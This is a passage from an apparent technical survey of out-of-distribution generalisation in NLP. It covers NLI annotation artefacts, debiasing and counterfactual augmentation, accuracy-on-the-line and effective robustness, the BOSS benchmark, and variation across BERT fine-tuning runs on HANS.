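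The small MultiNLI figure and the large Amazon one are compatible, partly because they measure different things. The 1.5 points is an average over every ordered pair of genres, so differences in difficulty cancel out, whereas Miller and colleagues report source drops from a single source. For RoBERTa-large, the worst source drop between two MultiNLI genres was 4.8 points. The two tests also change different amounts of text. A new MultiNLI genre brings new premises, but the same pool of workers wrote all the hypotheses, and their habits carried over. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 53.9% on genres it had trained on and 52.3% on genres it had not. A SQuAD model, by contrast, has to use the new passage to find the answer.

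Scores also fall less when the test text is more like the training text. The SQuAD models lost only 3.8 points on newspaper articles, which, like Wikipedia, are edited prose. When Calderon and colleagues split SQuAD's own Wikipedia articles by topic, the average drop was under half a point.

SNLI and SICK contain similar text but were built with different procedures. Tsuchiya calculated that only 0.15% of the words in SICK's test pairs are missing from SNLI's training pairs, so unfamiliar words can't explain the large drop in BERT's score when it is trained on SNLI and tested on SICK.

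### Removing the artefacts

If artefacts cause a drop, a model trained to ignore them should do better on other datasets. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) first showed this on an artificial task. The premise and hypothesis were single letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis when the two matched. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also had a "c" attached. An ordinary model learned to look for the "c" and scored 50%, the chance level, on test pairs without it. Two training methods that discourage reliance on the hypothesis both raised the score to 100% when their settings were strong enough. Only the artefact differed between the training and test data, so it caused the whole drop.

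Real datasets gave a much weaker result. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 method gives each training example a weight of 1/P, where P is the probability of its label given the hypothesis alone. In the earlier two-signal example, where the cue is right 90% of the time, an example that fits the cue would count about 1.1 times and an exception 10 times. The two groups would then carry equal weight, and the cue would predict nothing. In practice the team softened the weights slightly, because their estimates of P were imperfect. These are accuracies for DIIN, a strong model of the time, at the settings the team chose as removing the artefacts best:

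| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 87.0 | 78.9 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 62.0 | 54.5 |
| SNLI | SICK | 52.1 | 52.7 |
| SNLI | JOCI | 45.6 | 46.2 |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.2 | 66.7 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 68.5 | 61.4 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| MultiNLI | JOCI | 41.2 | 48.6 |

The only large gain was 7.4 points, from training on MultiNLI and testing on JOCI, the pair where the artefacts were misleading. Cross-dataset scores between SNLI and MultiNLI fell by more than 7 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the loss of clues that the two datasets share. The gains on SICK were half a point, and always answering "neutral" would score 56.5% there.

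Weighting also reduces the amount of usable data, which complicates the comparison. In the two-signal example, a tenth of the examples would carry half the total weight. By a standard approximation, the training set would be equivalent to an unweighted set only 36% of its size. This may explain some of the loss between SNLI and MultiNLI. A milder version of the weighting, which left more of the artefacts in place, did better on all eight tests in the table, as one would expect if the full version discarded too much usable data.

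Belinkov and colleagues trained models on SNLI and tested them on 12 other test sets. Their first method penalises a model if a second classifier can predict the label from the model's representation of the hypothesis. It improved nine of the 12 scores, mostly by less than two points. Their second method pairs some hypotheses with random premises. It improved only five scores, but by much more, including 31.1 points on SICK.

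Despite those large gains, the second method did no better on SICK, SPR, FN+ and Add-one RTE than always giving the most common label. It scored 56.8%, 65.4%, 57.0% and 83.5%, while the most common label would score 56.9%, 65.4%, 57.5% and 85.3%, by Poliak and colleagues' figures. The version that did best on Add-one RTE scored about 35% on SNLI, which is roughly chance, so it could probably no longer distinguish the labels. The other three versions still worked on SNLI, but their gains are not evidence of better inference. The team chose the settings for each target dataset using that dataset's own development data, which makes it easier to select a model that happens to favour its most common label.

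### Fourteen datasets and five remedies

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, compared the remedies under the same conditions. They trained on SNLI and averaged accuracy over 14 other datasets, counting MultiNLI's two test sets separately. Of nine ordinary models, BERT did best, with 90.6% on SNLI and 62.2% on average elsewhere. The other eight scored between 49.0% and 56.0% elsewhere, and always predicting the most common label scored 47.1%. A classifier using 19 hand-designed measures of similarity between the two sentences scored 54.0% on SNLI and 53.2% elsewhere, ahead of three of the neural networks on the other datasets.

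The hypothesis-only classifier fell from 66.9% on SNLI to 45.8% on the other datasets, slightly below the most common label. Averaged over this collection, SNLI's artefacts are worth nothing. The team then applied five methods for removing them to a simple network:

| Training method | SNLI | Average of 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6 | 49.4 |
| Weighting, as in the 2019 study | 75.4 | 49.9 |
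| Belinkov and colleagues' first method | 78.4 | 50.5 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Learned-Mixin | 56.4 | 51.1 |
| DRiFt | 71.3 | 52.7 |

DRiFt trains the network to correct what a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. The two Learned-Mixin methods also estimate how much to trust the hypothesis-only model on each example.

All five raised the cross-dataset average, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. This supports a small causal role for artefacts, though the gains may overstate it because the team chose the settings on validation data from the target datasets. InferSent, a similar network without such treatment, also scored 52.7%. BERT's lead over the simple network is almost four times DRiFt's gain.

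The source drop would be misleading here, because Learned-Mixin cut it from 30.2 points to 5.3 almost entirely by making the model worse on SNLI. The study trained only on SNLI, so it has no target drops.

### Editing the training examples

Researchers have also tried to break the link between artefacts and labels by adding examples. To make counterfactually edited data, a person changes an existing example just enough to change its label. If the word "not" appears both before and after the edit, it can't determine the label. *PairCFR* (2024) describes two such datasets that Kaushik and colleagues built: 2,440 film reviews, each with an edited version of the opposite sentiment, and 2,266 SNLI pairs, each with four edited versions.

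The edits make the SNLI set five times as large, so a fair comparison needs a larger set of ordinary examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) made that comparison in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Models trained on the edited data generalised no better than those trained on a similar amount of ordinary SNLI data, and sometimes did worse on challenge examples.

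The evidence from sentiment classification is more favourable. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and these looser edits improved scores on unfamiliar data more than minimal edits did, provided they stayed fairly close to the original. Minimal edits may help less because they are too alike. If most editors turn an entailment into a contradiction by swapping one noun, a model learns little beyond that swap, and the editors' habits become a new artefact in the data.

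### Changing one word

*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) took the opposite approach and kept the artefacts. The team chose a single noun, verb or adjective that occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis, and replaced it with the same new word in each. "A girl" might become "a woman" throughout, which leaves the label unchanged. The team used language models to suggest new words and kept only those that a model rated more probable in context than the original. One team member checked 100 finished variants from each of three sets and found that between 91% and 100% were sound. Hypothesis-only classifiers still scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MultiNLI ones, so models could still use their usual shortcuts.

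On average, models scored about as well on the variants as on the original examples. Scores fell only under a stricter measure, which counts an original as correct if the model gets at least a set share of its variants right. Most models matched their original accuracy only when that share was about half or lower, and from 60% upwards their scores were significantly worse.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals right, and each original has 20 variants. It labels all 20 variants correctly for 80 originals, 15 for another 10, and 3 for the remaining 10. Its average accuracy on the variants is 89%, but its score is only 80% if an original counts only when all its variants are labeled correctly.

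Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly. In their results, models that got an example right sometimes failed on near-copies of it. But replacing one ordinary word with another barely lowered scores on average, so this kind of change can't account for drops of 15 or 30 points between datasets. Errors were also unstable, since models that got the original wrong still got about 80% of the variants right.

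### Label definitions and a process of elimination

None of these experiments changed the labelling rule while keeping the sentences the same. The closest is a further comparison by Aghazadeh and colleagues. One of their metaphor datasets, LCC, exists in four languages under a single set of guidelines. Using a multilingual model and training sets of equal size, they tested on English LCC after training on other languages or on other English datasets:

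| Trained on | Accuracy on English LCC | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| LCC, English | 82.3 | – |
| LCC, Spanish | 78.0 | 4.3 |
| LCC, Russian | 78.0 | 4.3 |
| LCC, Farsi | 77.3 | 5.0 |
| VUA POS, English | 68.6 | 13.7 |
| VUA Verbs, English | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| TroFi, English | 60.5 | 21.8 |

Training in another language under the same guidelines lowered scores far less than training in English under different ones. These are target drops on a single test set, so the difficulty of the target can't explain the contrast. Different guidelines are the obvious explanation, but the English datasets also differ from LCC in subject matter and sentence length, and two of them cover only verbs.

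For SNLI and SICK, these experiments strengthen the case that conflicting labels cause the fall in scores, because they rule out other explanations. Models trained on SICK had already shown that the test isn't especially hard. The two datasets have nearly the same vocabulary, and removing artefacts by weighting raised DIIN's score by at most 1.6 points. However, the argument depends on how well the artefacts were removed, and the weighting dealt only with clues in the hypothesis. A model could also rely on how many words the two sentences share, and SICK's rule-made pairs may break that pattern even if both datasets follow the same labelling rules.

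Noisy labels are hard to separate from different definitions, because both appear as answers that a model would not predict from its training. In MERGE, every fine-tuned NLI model got the same 30 original problems wrong, and human labellers had disagreed widely on about two thirds of them. In one of these, two people sign copies of books, the hypothesis says the books are "their latest novel", and three of five labellers called it an entailment.

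## Comparisons across many models

A researcher choosing between two models often knows only their in-domain scores. In comparisons of hundreds of models, from very poor to very good, those scores usually track scores on other datasets much more closely than in the comparisons described so far. BERT-base beat T5-base on SNLI but lost to it on MultiNLI, and for D'Amour and colleagues' 1,000 genetic models, scores on British participants barely predicted scores on other participants. In both cases, the models had nearly equal in-domain scores.

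### One point per model

To compare many models, researchers train them on the same source dataset, varying their design, size, amount of training data and length of training. They test each model on held-out source examples and on the target dataset, then plot it as a point, with its in-domain score on the horizontal axis and its cross-dataset score on the vertical axis. A model on the diagonal does equally well on both tests, and a model's source drop is its vertical distance below the diagonal. If the points lie close to a single line, the in-domain score predicts the cross-dataset score.

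Researchers usually stretch both axes first, because a gain of one point means more at 98% than at 50%. One common choice is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

On the logit scale, the step from 50% to 75% is as long as the step from 75% to 90%, because each triples the odds. The probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution, spaces them similarly.

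### The linear pattern in image classification

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, made such plots from more than 3,000 trained models, all of them for images. For many pairs of datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

| Source dataset | Target dataset | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, which repeats CIFAR-10's construction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
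| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same categories but other images | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, which repeats ImageNet's construction | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |

R² is the share of the variation in target scores that the line between source and target scores accounts for. Of the target datasets, CINIC-10 comes closest to a cross-dataset test. Stopping training early, or using as little as 1% of the training images, changed a model's scores but kept it on the line. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as neural networks. The lines mostly ran below the diagonal, where source and target scores are equal, so the models lost points on the target dataset, but by a predictable amount.

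The Ben-David bound doesn't predict such a line, since it allows the target score to lie anywhere within a wide band. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line does appear. Suppose that each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of inputs, and that a classifier draws a straight boundary between them. Its accuracy then depends only on the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's spread. The probit scale shows this ratio directly, so an accuracy of 84.1% is plotted at 1 and 97.7% at 2. If the target's clouds are twice as wide in every direction, the ratio halves for every classifier. An accuracy of 97.7% falls to 84.1%, an accuracy of 84.1% falls to 69.1%, and all the classifiers lie on a line with a slope of one half. If the clouds widen in only some directions, classifiers that rely on those directions lose more accuracy than others, and the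 points scatter.

In some of the tests, the relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy was weaker. On tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data, models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95%. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, the interesting ones are those above it. Effective robustness is a model's vertical distance from the line, or how far its cross-dataset score exceeds the score that its in-domain score predicts. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the prediction for a model with in-domain score x as

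β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where expit turns a logit back into a percentage, and w and b are the slope and intercept of a line fitted to a set of baseline models. Effective robustness is the actual cross-dataset score minus β(x).

For example, let w be 1 and b be −ln 3, so that moving to the target dataset divides the odds of a right answer by three. An in-domain score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. An in-domain score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which become even, or 50%. Now compare two models:

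| Model | In-domain score | Cross-dataset score | Predicted score | Source drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 75 | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| Q | 75 | 60 | 50 | 15 | 10 |

P and Q have the same source drop, but only Q does better on the target dataset than its in-domain score predicts. A user would still prefer P, which scores 15 points higher on that dataset.

The measure has one clear advantage over the source drop. A hard target dataset lowers the baseline models' scores too, so its difficulty is already in the prediction. Unlike the target drop, effective robustness also needs no training set for the target. But it only compares a model with the baseline models. If all of them rely on the same shortcut, the line treats the resulting loss as normal. (Boglioni and colleagues also remove the effect of in-domain scores when they ask whether results on different target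 datasets agree with each other.)

### Question answering: 350 models trained on SQuAD

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied the method to text. They tested more than 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Four of the 15 are the test sets that researchers re-collected by SQuAD's procedure, and the other eleven come from the MRQA competition's collection. All the models that learned from examples learned from SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues averaged each model's F1 over the 15 datasets, plotted it against F1 on SQuAD, and fitted a line to the fully fine-tuned models:

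| How the model learned from SQuAD | Position |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on all of SQuAD, with an added layer that marks the answer | On the line, by construction |
| Fine-tuned on a few examples, with the same added layer | Close to the line |
| Fine-tuned on a few examples to write out the answer, with no added layer | Above the line |
| Shown examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights | Well above the line |
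| Given no examples | Well above the line |

Among the fully fine-tuned models, neither design nor size made much difference to effective robustness. More training on SQuAD reduced it. When Awadalla and colleagues raised the number of training examples for GPT-style models from 16 to 1,024, the models moved closer to the line. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best prompted model, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets.

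Adapters and LoRA were neither more nor less robust than ordinary fine-tuning. RXF and FreeLB, which expose a model to small disturbances during training to make it more robust, didn't help either. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that the earlier favourable results came from tasks other than question answering, and note that those studies compared only a few models. The small number of models may matter more, because a method that raises a model's score on both tests can look like a gain in robustness when compared with only two or three others, even if the second score is no higher than the overall trend predicts from the first. Small disturbances to SQuAD questions also don't much resemble trivia questions or film plots.

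### BOSS: five tasks and fifteen test datasets

A benchmark called BOSS extends the comparison to more tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, chose one training dataset and three test datasets for each:

| Task | Training dataset | Test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST |
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen |
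| NLI | MultiNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI |
| Finding names | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT |
| Question answering | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA |

Yuan and colleagues required the training datasets to be large and varied. They took at most one test dataset from each source of text and avoided any whose sentences resembled the training data, which they measured using a neural network's representations. Among the rest, they preferred the datasets on which a model trained on the training data lost the most points.

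That last rule builds in a large source drop. For sentiment analysis, a T5 model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9 on Amazon, and these are its scores on the six candidates:

| Candidate | Score | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|
| DSC | 95.6 | No |
| IMDb | 92.7 | No |
| Yelp | 89.3 | No |
| SST | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval | 49.9 | Yes |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | Yes |

The average source drop is 33.5 points on the three chosen datasets and −1.6 on the three rejected ones. The datasets weren't chosen only for low scores, and DSC and IMDb are easier because they have only two labels. A benchmark meant to stay difficult for years needs hard tests, but the average drop on BOSS doesn't estimate how much models usually lose on a new dataset. The selection rule also puts models similar to that T5 at a disadvantage against other kinds.

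The rule also doesn't separate poor transfer from tests that are hard or badly matched. The main results include no model fine-tuned on any of the 15 test datasets, so they give no target drops. On ContractNLI, for example, the fine-tuned model scored 37.1, while two models without NLI fine-tuning both scored 46.29, probably by giving every example the same label.

### Lines, bends and a V

Yuan and colleagues varied model size, the number of training steps and examples, and the share of weights trained, then compared in-domain and cross-dataset scores. Cross-dataset scores rose linearly with in-domain scores in sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and most of the toxicity detection tests. They rose more slowly than in-domain scores, so the source drop (the gap between the two) grew as the models improved.

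In question answering, the cross-dataset score rose slowly and then quickly as the in-domain score improved. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn SQuAD's shortcuts first and the task itself later. The scale could explain part of the bend, since they plotted ordinary percentages. If a target dataset always divides the odds of a right answer by nine, the relation is a straight line on a logit scale. In percentages, a rise from 50% to 80% in-domain then raises the cross-dataset score from 10% to 31%, and a further rise to 90% raises it to 50%, so the same relation looks like slow growth followed by fast growth.

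For NLI, the plots were mostly V-shaped: as MultiNLI scores rose, ANLI scores first fell and then recovered, staying between roughly 28% and 38%. Yuan and colleagues again attribute this to a shortcut, such as counting the words that the two sentences share, which middling models use and better ones learn to ignore. ANLI's collection method would produce the same shape. Its workers wrote examples to fool particular models, so a model that has learned the same patterns as those models should score below the 33% or so expected from a model that has learned nothing.

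BOSS also tests five methods meant to improve robustness, but they rarely improved much on plain fine-tuning. FreeLB helped most, with small gains on over half the datasets. It raised the score from 93.1 to 93.5 on SQuAD and from 63.8 to 65.0 on NewsQA. Both changes raise the odds by about 6%, so the larger gain in points on NewsQA is roughly what a line with a slope of 1 would predict.

### Models with different training data

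Effective robustness assumes that the in-domain test is in-domain for every model. Shi and colleagues took image models trained on either ImageNet or YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and tested them all on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was used as the in-domain test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when that test was drawn from YFCC. A model does worse on an "in-domain" test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers the prediction for its target score and makes its actual score look better by comparison.

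Their remedy is to use one in-domain test for each training dataset and predict the target score from both:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

With a second in-domain test, the baseline is a plane instead of a line. In one comparison, the average effective robustness of ImageNet models on CIFAR-10.2 was 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only in-domain test, and 0.6 points when ImageNet was added as a second.

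The same problem affects Awadalla and colleagues' prompted models. SQuAD is also an unfamiliar dataset for a model that has never trained on it. Such a model may be above the line because it handles new questions unusually well, or only because it lacks the extra points that fine-tuning gives on SQuAD. The best prompted and best fine-tuned models nearly tie on the other 15 datasets, which fits the second explanation.

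Earlier training on the target dataset can also put a model above the line. Dutt and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models on SNLI and tested them on MultiNLI, which had probably already been part of the models' training data. A line on the logit scale fits the study's six BERT, RoBERTa and OPT models well (R² is about 0.95) and predicts MultiNLI scores of 71% for T5-base and 83% for T5-large. The actual scores were 81.4% and 87.3%, so the models' effective robustness was about 10 and 5 points, much of which may come from the earlier training on MultiNLI.

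### When a better in-domain score means a worse score elsewhere

Models with higher in-domain scores can also do worse on another dataset. In BOSS, the models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on AdvCivil, a set of toxic comments that Yuan and colleagues had altered automatically until a model misjudged them. Yuan and colleagues suspect that models with higher in-domain scores relied more on shortcuts that the alterations removed.

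Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified conditions that produce a reversal without an attack on the model. They used handwritten digits whose colour partly indicated the label, made some of the training labels wrong, and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The test data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. The two scores rose together when few training labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were. More than 400 models trained on satellite images gave the same result when half the training labels were subject to noise. When the networks did not fit every label, the relation stayed positive but was weaker than with clean labels.

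The explanation is that nothing relevant in a mislabelled example points to its label, so a network can fit it only by using irrelevant details. These details do little harm in-domain, but they can change together in another dataset. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier. In a simplified case where every irrelevant feature has a weight of 1, their theorem puts the chance that the shift overturns a correct positive answer at no less than

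1 − exp(−n(γ − C/n)² / 2σ²)

where n is the number of irrelevant features in use, γ is how far the shift pushes each one against the classifier on average, σ is how much that push varies, and C is the largest margin by which the classifier was right. With γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 5, the chance is at least 46% for 20 irrelevant features and over 99.9% for 100. More training data doesn't help, because it brings more wrong labels to fit and so more irrelevant features.

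Both experiments used images and far more noise than most text datasets contain. Language models also usually train for only a few passes over the data, so they leave many wrong labels unlearned. The result is therefore better evidence that the line can break than that it often does in cross-dataset tests of text.

### Whether such tests detect shortcuts

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a target dataset which produces a straight upward line is probably a poor test for shortcuts, although the line seems to suggest that higher in-domain scores don't come from shortcuts that fail elsewhere. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.), states that for a good test, the shortcut's link with the label must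 reverse, or at least become much weaker, in the target dataset.

In the two-signal example from the theory section, a cue left by the writers is right 90% of the time in the source dataset, and a real feature of the task is right 80% of the time. Let p be the share of disagreements between the two in which a model follows the cue. Its in-domain score is 80 + 10p. On a target dataset where the cue is right c% of the time and the feature is still right 80% of the time, its score is 80 + (c − 80)p. If c is 50, models that use the cue more score higher in-domain and lower on the target, so a line plotting target score against in-domain score slopes down. If c is 85, these models score higher on both datasets and the line slopes up, so the target dataset fails to expose their use of the shortcut.

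Salaudeen and colleagues examined the leading test datasets and found that most still show the upward line. The models in the example differ only in how much they use the cue, but real models also differ in how well they detect the feature, and better detection raises both scores. An upward line across very different models is therefore weaker evidence against a test than the example suggests.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a second team with the same lead author (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded which models got which examples right in the target datasets. They then searched for a subset on which models with higher in-domain scores did worse, and checked it on models left out of the search. In CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless comments, they tested 710 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2.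 The subset contained about 25,000 of the 52,823 test comments. On the full test set, models with higher in-domain scores still tended to do better.

The team attributes such subsets to shortcuts. Wrong labels could have a similar effect, because a better model is more likely to give the right answer and be marked wrong. The team argues against this explanation because the most often missed examples showed almost no relation in either direction. That rules out wrong labels on examples that nearly every model misses, but perhaps not doubtful labels on examples where models disagree. In a cross-dataset test, conflicting labelling rules could also produce a subset on which better models score lower, since the model that has best learned the source dataset's rule would lose the most points.

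Measuring shortcut use directly avoids some of this uncertainty. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied question-answering models trained only on SQuAD, including five that are among the most downloaded. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, they measured how much accuracy fell on SQuAD questions that the shortcut couldn't solve. They then ranked the models by this reliance and by their scores on each dataset. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, measures how well the two agree:

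| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with ranking by shortcut use |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |
| Average ranking over five target datasets | 0.76 |

TriviaQA, the fifth target dataset, did best, at above 0.8. The in-domain score was almost as good a guide as the average over five other datasets, and a much better one than SearchQA or NaturalQuestions. Part of the reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as heavily as a model trained on SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues therefore question averaging over many datasets, which Awadalla and colleagues did. The comparison by Štefánik and colleagues covers few models and only already known shortcuts, so the exact figures could change with more of either.

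### Estimating scores without target labels

Researchers can predict a new model's cross-dataset score from its in-domain score if they know the line relating the two, but fitting that line normally takes labelled target examples. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, showed that the line can be estimated without labels by measuring how often two models give the same answer. When the accuracies of many neural networks lay on a line, the rates of agreement between pairs of them also lay on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For ImageNet-V2, the slope was 0.946 for accuracy and 0.972 for agreement.

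To use the method, a researcher measures agreement between many pairs of models on source examples and on unlabelled target examples, converts the rates to the probit scale and fits a line. If the points lie close to the line, the researcher applies it to a model's in-domain accuracy to predict its accuracy on the target dataset. Suppose the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −0.3. An in-domain accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale, and 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 is 0.724, so the predicted target accuracy is about 77%.

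Where the agreement points formed a clear line, the estimates were off by an average of 2 percentage points or less. On the hospital slides, neither accuracy nor agreement formed a line, so a researcher without labels would have had some warning that the estimates might be unreliable. The method worked only for neural networks. Nearly all the tests used images, though Baek and colleagues also looked for the pattern in SQuAD models tested on Amazon reviews.

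Agreement between models can't show whether two datasets use different labelling rules. If models trained on SNLI all applied its convention that both sentences describe the same scene to SICK, they would agree on wrong answers, and the accuracy estimated from their agreement would be too high. Models that rely on the same shortcut could also agree on wrong answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting scores without labels, found that current methods fail on image datasets whose groups differ in a strong misleading cue, but not on those without such a cue.

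## Comparisons within one model: repeated runs and checkpoints

A strong model tends to beat a weak one on almost any test, so two target datasets can rank a set of models in the same order even if they test different abilities. When Boglioni and colleagues trained four sizes of the language model OPT on SNLI, the largest beat the smallest on MultiNLI (86.0 against 78.6), on HANS (58.8 against 51.4) and on RTE, an older NLI test set (70.7 against 66.4). The three test sets may measure the same ability, or the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, may just be better at most things than the smallest, with 2.7 billion.

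Studying one model at a time removes that ambiguity, because size, design and pretraining stay fixed. Researchers can fine-tune the model several times with different random seeds and compare the finished runs, or save checkpoints during a run and compare those.

### How HANS works

The best-known experiment with repeated runs uses HANS as its test set. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to detect three shortcuts. The most general is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. For example, a model using this shortcut answers "entailment" for the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the lawyer may not have visited anyone. The other two shortcuts are narrower versions of the first that apply only when the hypothesis is, respectively, an unbroken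 stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it.

HANS contains 1,000 sentence pairs generated from each of 30 templates. It has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs, so a model that always used them would score 100% on that half and 0% on the other. Guessing would score 50% on each half.

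Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage a model from using the first shortcut. The shortcut applies to few training pairs, and it is right on 2,158 of them and wrong on 261, so it works 89% of the time. If the 9,815 examples in MultiNLI's development set contain such pairs in the same proportion, the shortcut is wrong on only six or seven, and a model that missed them all would lose about 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. The in-domain score is therefore almost no help in telling whether a model uses the shortcut.

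### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the label. In-domain accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swap the subject and object, such as the doctor and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

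These are the results for five of the 15 templates on which the shortcuts fail:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 72 | 45 |
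| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first three templates in the table are examples of underspecification, since the runs differed widely on them despite doing equally well on MultiNLI. The last two are examples of structural failure. All 100 runs failed on them, so the random seed does not explain those failures.

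A greater overall tendency to answer "non-entailment" in some runs explains little of the variation in accuracy on these pairs, because accuracy on the entailed pairs that test the word-overlap shortcut stayed between 93% and 98%.

Across 100 runs, BERT averaged 19% on swaps, with a standard deviation of 17 points. In the original HANS paper it scored 0%, which could easily have given readers the mistaken impression that BERT can't use the difference between a subject and an object. If two teams each trained BERT once by the same method, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 24 points. If each team averaged five runs, it would still be about 11 points.

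Scores on ordinary target datasets should vary less than this, since few pairs in those datasets resemble the ones in the table. Even within HANS, the variation is concentrated in the pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails. These pairs make up a sixth of the dataset, and McCoy and colleagues found scores from 5% to 55% on them. That 50-point difference changes the overall HANS score by about eight points.

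### Where the runs differ

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training can reach many different solutions that are equally good in-domain. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for those solutions in the same 100 runs. They used the loss surface, in which a model's weights are the coordinates of a point and its loss (a measure of its error) is the height at that point. Training moves downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley.

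To test whether two runs A and B ended in the same valley, the team mixed their weights in varying proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A. The two runs are in the same low-loss region if the loss stays low along the whole line, and are separated by a region of higher loss if it rises in between.

The 100 runs fell into two groups, with ridges in the MultiNLI loss between the groups but not within them. On the HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, the smaller group of 12 runs averaged 9.6%, against 30.1% for the larger group, and none of the 12 scored above about 16%. On MultiNLI, the smaller group averaged 83.9% and the larger group 84.4%. Juneja and colleagues found the groups from MultiNLI loss alone, so a researcher could in principle spot a bad run without HANS.

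Scores in the larger group still had a standard deviation of 11 points, though, and by these figures the split between the groups accounts for only about 30% of the total variation. The smaller group tended to do better on another of the three shortcuts, so neither group had simply learned to generalise.

The pattern may also be specific to BERT. RoBERTa, which has the same design but longer pretraining, did better on HANS, and its runs showed no clear groups. When the task was to judge whether two questions are paraphrases, BERT runs did form two groups, but their scores on the challenge set differed by only about one point.

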